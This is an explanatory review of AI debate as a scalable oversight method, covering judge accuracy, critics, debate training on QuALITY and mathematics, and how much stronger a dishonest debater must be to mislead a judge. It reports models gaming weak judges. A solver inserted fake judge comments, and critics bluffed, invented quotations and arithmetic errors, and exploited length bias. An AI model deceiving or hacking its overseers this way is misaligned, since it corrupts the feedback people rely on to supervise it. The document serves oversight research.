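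When the judge and the debaters see the same material, there is no good evidence that more persuasive debaters make the judge more accurate, and little sign that they make it less accurate.

### What a critic adds

A later experiment, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, dropped the requirement that one side defend a wrong answer. One model, the proposer, solves a problem, and a copy of it, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. Both then argue for their positions, and a weaker model from the same company judges whether the solution is correct. In the baseline, called open consultancy, the proposer explains its solution without a critic. The judge sees the problem and the solution in both cases, so nothing is hidden from it.

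The problems were 976 competitive programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule and produce a grid of coloured cells. The researchers could check every solution automatically.

They didn't use plain accuracy, because a judge who approves everything scores well if most solutions are right. They used macro-F1. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", this measure combines precision (how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it) with recall (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it):

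F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 60.8% of the solutions are right, a judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because it never catches a wrong one.

The table lists the gains over consultancy, in points, for the five pairs of models. The macro-F1 gains come from the paper, and the accuracy gains come from *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later account by the same team, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal.

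| Proposer and critic / judge | Task | Solved alone by proposer / judge | Gain in macro-F1 | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 | +7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | +10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | +10.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | +1.3 |
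| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | +0.6 |

Debate helped the first three judges and did nothing for the other two. The three judges improved mainly by catching wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of right solutions they rejected barely changed. A critic can give the judge something concrete, such as an input that makes a program fail. Checking that input is much easier than finding it, so a judge who solves only one puzzle in eight alone can still benefit.

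The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers gave the largest Qwen pair a simpler judging prompt, the consultancy judge improved and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They treat the smaller figure as the reliable one for that pair.

#### What separates the successes from the failures?

All five critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that can't explain why only three of the five pairs succeeded. The researchers instead suggest that the difference was whether the critic was better than the judge. In the three successful pairs, the critic classified solutions more accurately than the judge did when it saw only the solution. With gpt-oss, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the small Qwen pair it was better by only 0.7 points.

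They also read samples of the transcripts to see whether judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves. Judges in the successful pairs did so in 88% to 100% of cases when given a full debate or a full consultancy. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates. When a critic was present, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The small Qwen judge worked through the problem in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

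The paper therefore concludes that debate helps only when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge treats the critic's claims as something to check, but it warns that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the data can't show which one matters. The successful pairs also contain the most capable models, and two of the three worked on logic puzzles, which are much harder than the programming tasks, so general ability could also explain the split.

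Elasky and colleagues later reported results that cast doubt on the checking condition. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judges are probably rubber-stamping the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution independently. Some of the drop must come from harder questions, since the critic's mistakes won't be on the easy ones. But in the original paper, the successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, as one would also expect if they were copying it.

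The transcript study doesn't rule out copying, because it counted checking only in correct verdicts. A judge may work through the problem carefully and still accept the critic's mistake. If copying explains most of the gain, the judge benefits because the critic is accurate and free to give its own answer. A critic with the same skill but an assigned wrong answer would presumably mislead the judge.

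#### One critique was enough

Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairs gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. The researchers suggest a cheaper way to label answers, in which a model writes a solution, a separate critic checks it once, and the judge reads both.

Kenton and colleagues also found no significant difference between one round of debate and three. Akbir Khan had argued that much of the value of debate lies in how the two arguments interact. These results give little support to this, at least for models that haven't been trained to debate. Training may change this, since an extra rebuttal did help a deliberately weakened judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

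#### Is this still debate?

In their later account, Elasky and colleagues added mathematics problems and ran them with three of the same pairs of models, which makes eight combinations of models and task. They report that debate beat consultancy in five. Their results also include judges who saw only the solution, with no explanation from anybody, and this comparison is less flattering:

| Judge and task | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
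|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.5, logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20B, mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

All figures are macro-F1. In mathematics, debate counts as a success for the gpt-oss judge only in comparison with consultancy, which it beat by 6.4 points. The judge did just as well when it read the solution alone. The proposer's explanations lowered its score, and adding the critic only brought the score back up. The three judges in the top rows gained by either comparison, scoring 15 to 19 points higher with debate than when they read the solution alone.

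One of Julian Michael's two objections in the discussion under the post was that macro-F1 favours debate, because it rewards judges who split their verdicts more evenly, even if they guess. The team calculated what guessing would produce for the larger Qwen judge on code. Its verdicts were 79% positive in debate and 86% positive in consultancy. Random verdicts in those proportions would differ by about one point of macro-F1, but the observed gap was 14 points. The accuracy figures support the same conclusion, so this objection seems answered.

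His other objection is more serious for the question of persuasion. He said the set-up sounded like a grader with extra help, since the critic is free to agree and nobody has to defend a false claim. Elasky and colleagues agree that their format is collaborative and say they also want to test a competitive one. Their result is good evidence that an independent critique helps a weaker judge who can see everything, but we can infer little from it about what would happen if the critic became more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

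### Judges near the ceiling and judges out of their depth

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* kept the two assigned sides and compared verdicts before and after a debate. People improved, as described in the previous section. The study also gave debates on the same topics to eight language models, with mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = 0.068). These percentages are consistent with 11 more correct verdicts out of 198 and 12 fewer out of 190.

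Neither change is convincing by itself. The same study includes more than 40 experiments with model judges, and a couple of those should reach p < 0.05 by chance. Both model judges were also right about 85% of the time before they read anything, so they had little room to improve. The human judges began at 41%, so the difference between the human and model results comes partly from how many answers the judges already knew, and doesn't by itself show that people are better judges.

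Judges much weaker than the debaters do badly because they lack skill, not information. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) studies free-form debate, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing debate with a cooperative procedure. Jiang and colleagues gave pairs of strong models expert-level questions in science and other fields and kept 620 on which the two disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. In debate, each strong model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative procedure, the two looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could switch to the other's answer.

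Averaged over all conditions, the results were:

| Method | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge answers alone | 19.6% |
| Judge reads a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge reads two independent explanations | 57.0% |
| Judge reads a cooperative discussion | 62.1% |
| No judge, always take the stronger model's answer | 64.6% |

Most of the 30 points that debate appears to add to the judge's accuracy come from how the questions were selected. The judge alone has to choose among many options, while a debate presents two answers, one of which is always right. A coin flip between those two would score 50%, so the judge's 49.2% with debate is no gain. Gemma-3-4B scored between 41% and 52% on every set of questions. GPT-4o-mini reached 69% in one condition on GPQA, but it answered only about a third of the hardest questions correctly, and on those it did much better with two independent explanations than with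 a debate.

The cooperative method's results don't show that the judge learned to check anything, either. The two strong models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge adopted the agreed answer in 605 out of 607. The method's accuracy is therefore almost entirely that of the models' consensus, and on average it was slightly lower than the accuracy of the stronger model alone. When both models settled on the wrong answer, neither argued against it. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honest and say that both methods are similarly vulnerable if they aren't, so the cooperative method is better suited to combining the opinions of trustworthy models than to supervising untrustworthy ones.

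With one of the pairs of strong models, cooperation beat debate by 6.3 points when the judges were weakest, but debate won by about 3 points when the judges were stronger.

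## Does the gain hold when debaters are trained to win the judge over?

In the studies covered so far, researchers made debaters more persuasive by using better models, writing better instructions or choosing among samples. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, with the judge's verdict as the reward. Results from training are encouraging but modest. In the best study on QuALITY, training raised judge accuracy by about four percentage points. In mathematics, a model trained against a critic took much longer to start fooling a weak judge than a model trained alone, but only when the researchers kept the critic's messages short.

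### Why choosing among samples is a weak test

Best-of-N only picks among arguments the model already writes, so it is at most N times as likely to pick a particular argument as the model is to write it in one try. If the model writes an argument once in a million tries, best-of-16 would pick it at most 16 times in a million, however well it works on the judge. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and after thousands of debates a trick that wins verdicts can appear in almost every speech.

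Selection treats each question separately, while a trained model carries what worked on one question over to the next, so training favours tricks that work across questions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team trained models on only a fifth of its mathematics problems and found that skill at pleasing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. The team suggests this is because a judge's weak points are much the same on every problem, while the mathematics differs.

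Valentine argued in a forum discussion that best-of-N, in which the judge chooses the arguments, reasonably approximates "moderate amounts of RL training". He agreed that real training would optimize the debaters much harder and spread their ratings further apart.

Some evidence supports his view. Earlier research on reward models, which stand in for human raters in RLHF, found that best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning trace a similar curve of accuracy against win rate, but reinforcement learning goes further along it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, cites this result in defence of best-of-N, but warns that the match is less clear when both players are improving. Khan and colleagues' best-of-N debaters made the judge more accurate, but such a curve can rise and then fall, and their result could come from the early part.

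### Trained debaters on QuALITY

Ansh Radhakrishnan described the first attempt to train debaters to win the judge over in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. He trained versions of Claude 2 on 1,586 QuALITY questions and tested them on 500 others. Each debater wrote one opening statement without seeing its opponent's, because earlier models had failed to engage with each other's arguments. The winner's reward was the gap between the judge's scores for the two answers, and the loser's penalty was the same size.

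The debaters won more often as training went on, and best-of-N selection added to this gain, so training did more than reproduce the effect of selection. But the judge's accuracy didn't clearly rise with the debaters' ratings. Radhakrishnan attributes this to the models' limited ability at the time.

Training the judge as well as the debaters, by showing it the correct answers, raised accuracy from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge given only the questions stayed near 67%. These averages cover all the debaters, strong and weak, so the improvement came from a better judge, not from more persuasive debaters.

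#### What does the opponent contribute?

The NYU Alignment Research Group trained smaller open models and introduced two baselines that are harder to beat than ordinary consultancy. Both use two consultants, one arguing for each answer, each trained to persuade a judge who hears no one else. In ensembled consultancy, the judge rates each consultant's case separately and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side.

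In double consultancy on Maren's story, one consultant would make its best case for the fire and the other its best case for the captain, each without seeing what the other wrote. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must therefore come from training against an opponent or replying to one.

In the group's preliminary experiments, each side gave only one speech. More skilled debaters made the judge more accurate, but double consultancy showed nearly the same trend, and the two protocols were about equally accurate overall (p = 0.38). Earlier results in which debate accuracy rises with debater skill may therefore show only that better models make better cases, which the judge can then compare.

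The group also tried to hack the judge by hand, using GPT-4-Turbo, the same judge Khan and colleagues used. The judge's error rate rose by 10 points when the wrong side's speech began and ended with a sentence restating the question and the wrong answer. It rose by the same amount when the speech ended with a line declaring the speaker the winner in the format of the judge's own verdict. A debater could plausibly find such simple tricks in training.

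Both tricks stopped working after the group fine-tuned the judge (trained it further) on verdicts from human judges in earlier studies. The judge's accuracy also rose from 69% to 74%. This is an easy fix for two known weaknesses, but it can't show that the judge would resist tricks nobody had thought of.

#### A gain of four points

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) extended this work to two-round debates. They again fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, to give calibrated probabilities. Without fine-tuning, the judge sided with the consultant 72% of the time even before the consultant had learned to persuade it.

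The debaters were copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. Arnesen and colleagues first trained it on transcripts of earlier debates, then used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two of its own outputs. The model debated itself, writing two alternative speeches for the same side at each turn. The debate continued from each speech, and the judge's final confidence served as that speech's score.

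Ordinary DPO records only which speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used how much better it was. If the two speeches ended with the judge giving that side probabilities r1 and r2, the training target for preferring the first speech was

1 / (1 + e^(−7(r1 − r2)))

With 70% against 50%, the target is about 80%. With 52% against 50%, it is about 53%, so the model learns little from such a small difference.

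The fully trained debater won 82.5% of debates against the version that had learned only from transcripts. Judge accuracy in self-play was 4 points higher with the fully trained debater (p < 10⁻⁶), on 433 questions the debaters hadn't trained on. Neither the debaters nor the judge trained on the correct answers.

The four-percentage-point gain in accuracy is small compared with the gain in persuasiveness. A win rate of 82.5% corresponds to a lead of about 270 Elo points. If judge accuracy rose from about 75% to 79%, which fits the average of 77% across all stages of training, the advantage of arguing for the right answer grew by only about 40 Elo points. By this rough calculation, training improved the debater almost as much at arguing for wrong answers (about 250 points) as at arguing for right ones (about 290).

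The consultant also became more convincing with training, and the judge accepted 50% of its answers, up from 36%. But the judge was no more accurate with the trained consultant than with the untrained one. The table shows accuracy under each protocol, averaged over the stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, separately | 72% |
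| Double consultancy | Both cases together | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases together, from debaters trained against each other | 77% |

Most of debate's nine-point lead over consultancy comes from letting the judge compare both sides. Arnesen and colleagues found that judges were just as accurate when each side gave only one speech, so the debaters' replies added little.

The stronger evidence for training against an opponent is that judge accuracy rose as the debaters trained but not as the consultants trained, even when the judge read both consultants' speeches side by side. By the end of training, the debater also quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though that drop was barely significant, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech repeated ones from its first.

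The debaters don't seem to have learned tricks that work only on the judge they trained against. When GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, judged the same models, the debaters' win rates had a 0.98 correlation with those under the original GPT-4-Turbo judge. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so much of what they had learned worked only on the original judge. Both judges come from the same company and may share weaknesses, so a judge from another developer would have been a harder test.

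This is the most direct evidence that training debaters to win helps a judge. But it comes from a small model with a modest amount of training and a judge who couldn't see the story, and a much more heavily trained model might learn strategies this one didn't.

### When the debater chooses its own answer

On QuALITY, researchers assign the debaters their answers, so they can measure only whether the judge picks the right one. But developers would train a model through debate to get better answers from it. More recent studies therefore use a solver and a critic, much as Elasky and colleagues did, and the judge decides whether the solver's own solution is correct. These studies can also measure the solver's accuracy, which doesn't have to rise or fall with the judge's.

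Suppose the solver writes 100 solutions, of which 70 are right. The table shows three invented judges.

| Judge | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Judge accuracy | MCC | Solver's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 63 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 84% | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Fooled by the solver | 69 of 70 | 27 of 30 | 72% | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| Intimidated by the critic | 14 of 70 | 1 of 30 | 43% | 0.21 | 0.15 |

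The intimidated judge is much less accurate than the fooled one, but it gives the solver a stronger incentive to be right. It approves 20% of right solutions and 3% of wrong ones, a gap of 17 points. The fooled judge approves nearly everything, and its gap is 9 points. Reinforcement learning depends on this gap, because a solver learns little if wrong solutions earn almost the same reward as right ones. Arcadia Alignment notes that the solver can improve even if the judge doesn't, as long as the verdicts are informative on average.

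MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely a judge's verdicts follow the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions that the judge approves, TN the wrong ones it rejects, FP the wrong ones it approves and FN the right ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

MCC is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth, and −1 for one that is always wrong. Like macro-F1, it doesn't give a high score to a judge that approves nearly everything. Because it counts errors in both directions, the fooled judge's MCC is nearly the same as the intimidated judge's. It therefore detects judges fooled by the solver as well as those fooled by the critic.

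### Simulating training with a tree of samples

Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheap way to predict what training would do in this setting. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some experiments it also wrote 20 rebuttals to each critique. A weaker open model, Qwen3.6-35B, then judged every branch of this tree with a single "yes" or "no", and the score was the probability it gave to "yes". Generating the whole tree cost about $500 per problem.

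They worked from the end of the tree to the beginning. For each solution, they selected the critiques that hurt it most with the judge, and gave the solution the average score it kept against those critiques. They then selected the solutions with the best of these scores. The selection uses a formula instead of new samples. If an item ranks r-th from the bottom in a pool of N, the chance that it is the best of n random draws is

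(r/N)^n − ((r−1)/N)^n

The top solution of 50 has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, about 18% when n is 10 and about 33% when n is 20. The researchers could therefore set the selection pressure on the solver and the critic separately. Khan and colleagues' dummy replies did not let them control the opponent in this way.

The main experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed, drawn from competitive programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs in the programming language Lean. On the programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest, without a critic, raised the solver's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so selection alone was enough to produce judge hacking. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points.

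Adding a critic reversed the loss in accuracy on the programming problems and also helped on the proofs. A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but lowered it on the proofs. Debate improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles more than letting Sonnet use the same number of extra words for its own reasoning, but the extra reasoning worked better on the proofs.

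Selecting the most damaging critiques, however, made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy. A critic that simply followed its instructions to attack did as well as one picked for its success with the judge. If this held under real training, developers could leave out the adversarial part and train only the solver. Arcadia Alignment does not conclude this, because the estimates get noisier as selection gets stronger, and a trained critic may start to matter only once the solver has learned to get around an ordinary one.

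#### A winning critique with the wrong number

One of the group's examples shows what selection on the critic's side can reward. The problem asks how many moves a random walk takes on average to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M joined at a centre. The solution used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which fits the sample case in the problem but not all cases. One critic tried several small cases and found no failure, but still insisted that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic claimed that with two arms of length one the true answer is 4, while the formula gives 6, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

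The true answer in that case is 5, because the walker's first move takes it to the end of one arm and reaching the opposite end takes four more moves on average. So the critic was right that the formula fails there but gave the wrong value. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but a judge that accepts a wrong calculation in support of a true verdict would probably accept an equally confident wrong calculation against a correct program.

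### A critic that learned to bluff

Another team used reinforcement learning to train a solver and a critic on competition mathematics. Both were copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the judge was a much weaker 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The solver's accuracy rose over training and ended higher than when it trained against the same judge without a critic, but lower than when it trained on the correct answers.

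The judge got worse over the same period. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, and the judge rejected correct ones more and more often. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then denounced it in its final message, when the solver could no longer reply. A stronger judge slowed this decline but didn't prevent it.

This resembles the case of the intimidated judge. The critic earned a reward only when the judge rejected a solution, so it had an incentive to attack even correct ones. But the judge presumably still accepted correct solutions more often than incorrect ones, so the solver kept improving.

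The evidence is preliminary, since the main results come from one training run per condition. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* says the starting model had nearly mastered these problems, and suggests that the team limited the length of its hidden reasoning for that reason. Some of the solver's gain could therefore come from practice at reasoning briefly rather than from debate.

### Training against a weaker judge, with and without a critic

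The Google DeepMind experiments are the most thorough test so far. They concern reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a model gives the ratings. The team wanted to solve reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in its reward instead of doing the task.

The team trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the solver, on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the team never updated. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The solver started slightly below that and soon overtook it. This setup imitates a developer using last year's model to supervise this year's.

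The judge gave eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share in its favour. In debate, a copy of the solver acted as the critic and received the remaining share. If six of the eight verdicts favoured the solver, it got 0.75 and the critic got 0.25. Training in both roles updated the same model. The researchers used the correct answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run where the reward was based on them.

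| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Weak judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Weak judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the correct answers, but the whole gap was less than five points. The researchers estimate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, though they concede that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. The comparison pools three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and only one run used the correct answers.

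#### After the peak

The larger difference appeared as training continued. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC and the solver's accuracy fell. The solver had learned to put fake comments from the judge or a critic in its solutions. About 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

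With a critic, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak. Late in training, the solver still took mathematical shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it had not developed the impersonation habit. This stability matters more in practice than the two extra points at the peak, because when nobody knows the correct answers, a developer can't see when accuracy starts to fall and stop training at the right moment.

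Part of the judge's stability could come from the solver learning more slowly in debate, which needed a learning rate four times lower to stay stable and used only half of each batch to train the solver. A run without a critic but with the same slower training would help to test this. The higher peak and the absence of impersonation suggest that the critic did contribute. The researchers also matched solvers and critics from nearby points in training against each other and found that neither improved consistently after about 40% of the run, so training seems to have settled.

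The judge's MCC is the closest equivalent of judge accuracy for the question of persuasion. Debate training kept it from falling but did not clearly raise it, while the solver's accuracy rose. Arnesen and colleagues found that judge accuracy on QuALITY rose with the debaters' skill, but their study had no solver.

#### The critic had to be brief

These results depended on a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. In early runs without a limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments, as Khan and colleagues' judges had.

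The DeepMind team thinks that debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. Even with a 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and occasionally dominated the debate. The limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes debate training as promising but counts judge exploitation as an open problem. That seems right, because a word limit removes one known weakness, and debaters might find another in a longer or larger training run.

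Telling the critic to be honest didn't help. In some runs, it was told to confirm correct solutions and attack only errors that changed the answer. In others, it was told to present the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way in both. It attacked real gaps in the reasoning, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and rarely conceded.

In a separate experiment, the researchers kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the correct answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward instead depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. Since the critic evidently could learn to identify wrong solutions, much of the difficulty lay in convincing the judge. The researchers suspect that the judge was too inconsistent to learn from, or too resistant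 to changing its verdict.

#### Does the critic need to train too?

Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic did as well as a selected one, but the DeepMind team concludes that when a solver is being trained, the critic has to train with it. In the team's early experiments, critics that didn't train alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

The tasks and models differ, so the results may not conflict. But they differ in the way one would expect if selection is too weak a stand-in for training. An ordinary critic can handle a solver that only chooses among its usual solutions, because that solver doesn't develop new tricks, whereas a solver in training changes and leaves behind a critic that doesn't change with it. Arcadia Alignment suspected that its solver hadn't been under enough pressure to make a better critic worthwhile.

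The DeepMind team also tried having the judge pick the better of two solutions, without a critic. The solver hacked the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness. On QuALITY, comparing two cases side by side had given the judge much of debate's benefit, but one of the two answers was always right. Two solutions from the same solver can both be wrong, and the judge then rewards style.

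#### A weaker judge and an extra rebuttal

To see when additional rounds help, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge quickly. The judge's MCC held up better with a critic, and best when the solver could also give a rebuttal.

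The solver's accuracy followed the same order. With the rebuttal, it nearly matched the accuracy that the normal judge had produced with a critic alone. In early experiments, the normal judge gained nothing from a rebuttal, presumably because its performance was already holding up. These results are more favorable to longer debates than those of the inference-only studies, where extra rounds hardly mattered.

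The transcripts are less reassuring. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, often in capitals. The solver's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic. Yet the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after reading the rebuttal, and the extra turn improved the verdicts even though neither player behaved as the researchers had hoped.

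#### Players told to mislead

The DeepMind team also told the solver to give wrong answers, to test whether the reward could overcome bad instructions. Early in training the solver obeyed, making unexplained leaps and careless omissions and sometimes writing that it was supposed to answer wrongly. By the end it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as solvers with normal instructions. This happened both with and without a critic. As before, training with a critic led to higher peak accuracy and a more robust judge.

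When the researchers told the critic to push the weakened judge toward the wrong verdict, by defending wrong solutions and attacking right ones, it invented arithmetic errors and bluffed. The judge believed it, and training didn't correct this. The judge's MCC was lower than with a normally instructed critic, but the solver's peak accuracy was roughly the same.

The researchers call this a mild test because training can easily override an instruction. Their explanation is that solving the problem correctly was the easier way to win. The reward might not favor correct answers if the solver had learned to deceive during earlier training, or if a convincing wrong answer were easier to produce than a right one.

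## What happens when the dishonest debater is the stronger one?

If a dishonest debater is strong enough relative to its honest opponent, the judge will probably be less accurate than a coin flip. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have nearly always had a model debate a copy of itself. Khan and colleagues define judge accuracy as accuracy in self-play, so the honest and dishonest debaters improve together as judge accuracy rises. Arnesen and colleagues also measured judge accuracy in debates between copies of their trained debater, and in the DeepMind experiments one model learned both roles. These experiments didn't test what happens when only the dishonest debater improves.

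### Two debaters with different ratings

Elo ratings give a first estimate. For a debate between different models, Khan and colleagues predict the verdict by comparing the honest debater's rating for correct answers with the liar's rating for incorrect ones. Suppose the honest debater has an average rating of h and a truth advantage of A. Its rating when it argues for a correct answer is then h + A/2. If the liar is D points stronger on average and has the same truth advantage, its rating when it argues for an incorrect answer is h + D − A/2. The liar therefore leads this debate by D − A points, and

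judge accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − A)/400))

When D is 0, this reduces to the self-play formula. The table shows results for three values of the truth advantage, A. Khan and colleagues' 76% accuracy implies an A of roughly 200.

| Liar's lead, D | A = 100 | A = 200 | A = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −200 (honest side stronger) | 85% | 91% | 95% |
| 0 | 64% | 76% | 85% |
| 100 | 50% | 64% | 76% |
| 200 | 36% | 50% | 64% |
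| 400 | 15% | 24% | 36% |

When the dishonest debater's lead in persuasiveness equals the advantage the honest debater gets from arguing for the truth, the judge does no better than chance. When the lead is larger, the judge picks the wrong answer more often than the right one.

Average accuracy can hide how much worse the judge does when the dishonest debater is stronger. If arguing for the correct answer gives a debater a 200-point Elo advantage (A = 200) and one model is 200 points stronger than the other, the judge is right 91% of the time when the stronger model has the correct answer and 50% when it has the wrong one. The average is about 70%, only six percentage points below self-play.

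A probably changes as D grows, though the formula treats it as constant. If the two debaters have different truth advantages, A is the mean of the two. Khan and colleagues found that weaker debaters have smaller truth advantages, so a weak honest debater would lower A. So would a dishonest debater that had lost its trained reluctance to defend false answers.

Accuracy could also fall less than the formula predicts. Some questions have one decisive passage that even a weak debater will find and that no dishonest debater can explain away. If 40% of questions were like this, accuracy couldn't fall below 40%, however persuasive the dishonest debater became. The formula has no such minimum because it treats every question alike.

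### What the tournament implies

Khan and colleagues matched unequal models against each other in a tournament and published the win rate for each match. These win rates appear to be averages over both assignments of the right and wrong answers to the two models, since the tournament produced 80 win rates and the published list has 40 per judge. The researchers didn't report the judge's accuracy when the stronger model defended the wrong answer, but the averages put a limit on it.

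For example, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-32 won 81.9% of its debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-8. Suppose it won every debate in which it had the correct answer. To average 81.9%, it must still have won 63.8% of the debates in which it had the wrong one. So the judge was right in at most 36% of those debates. In general, if the stronger model wins a share w of its debates, the judge's accuracy when that model lies can't exceed

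2 × (1 − w)

This ceiling doesn't depend on Elo ratings or on any assumption about the truth advantage, but an actual estimate requires assuming a value for that advantage. For the table below, I assumed truth advantages of 100 and 200, found the lead D that reproduces each published win rate, and put it into the formula. The last two columns are therefore my calculations, not results that Khan and colleagues reported.

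| Stronger debater | Weaker debater | Win rate | Ceiling on accuracy when the stronger one lies | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, 16 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 86.5% | 27% | 20–24% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | 81.9% | 36% | 26–32% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | GPT-3.5-Turbo, plain | 77.4% | 45% | 32–39% |
| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 and 8 critiques | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 72.5% | 55% | 38–47% |
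| Claude 2.1, best-of-4 | Claude 2.1, plain | 59.9% | 80% | 54–65% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-16 | 53.5% | 93% | 60–72% |

Converting each win rate directly into a lead understates the gap. The stronger debater already wins nearly every debate in which it has the correct answer, so its average win rate doesn't reflect its full lead. An 81.9% win rate converts to 262 points, and with A at 200 the formula gives an accuracy of 41%, which is above the ceiling. The lead that fits the win rate is about 280 points if A is 100 and 330 if A is 200.

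GPT-4-Turbo picked the right answer 48% of the time without any debate. In the first three rows, a judge would have done worse than that after hearing a debate in which the dishonest debater was stronger. The last row is much less worrying because the two best model families were close in skill, so the judge would have lost little accuracy.

The dishonest debater can also be stronger without being a better model. In the third row, both debaters are GPT-3.5-Turbo, and the only difference is that one could choose from 16 drafts. A developer who gives both sides the same model but lets one use more computation could create a gap of this size by accident.

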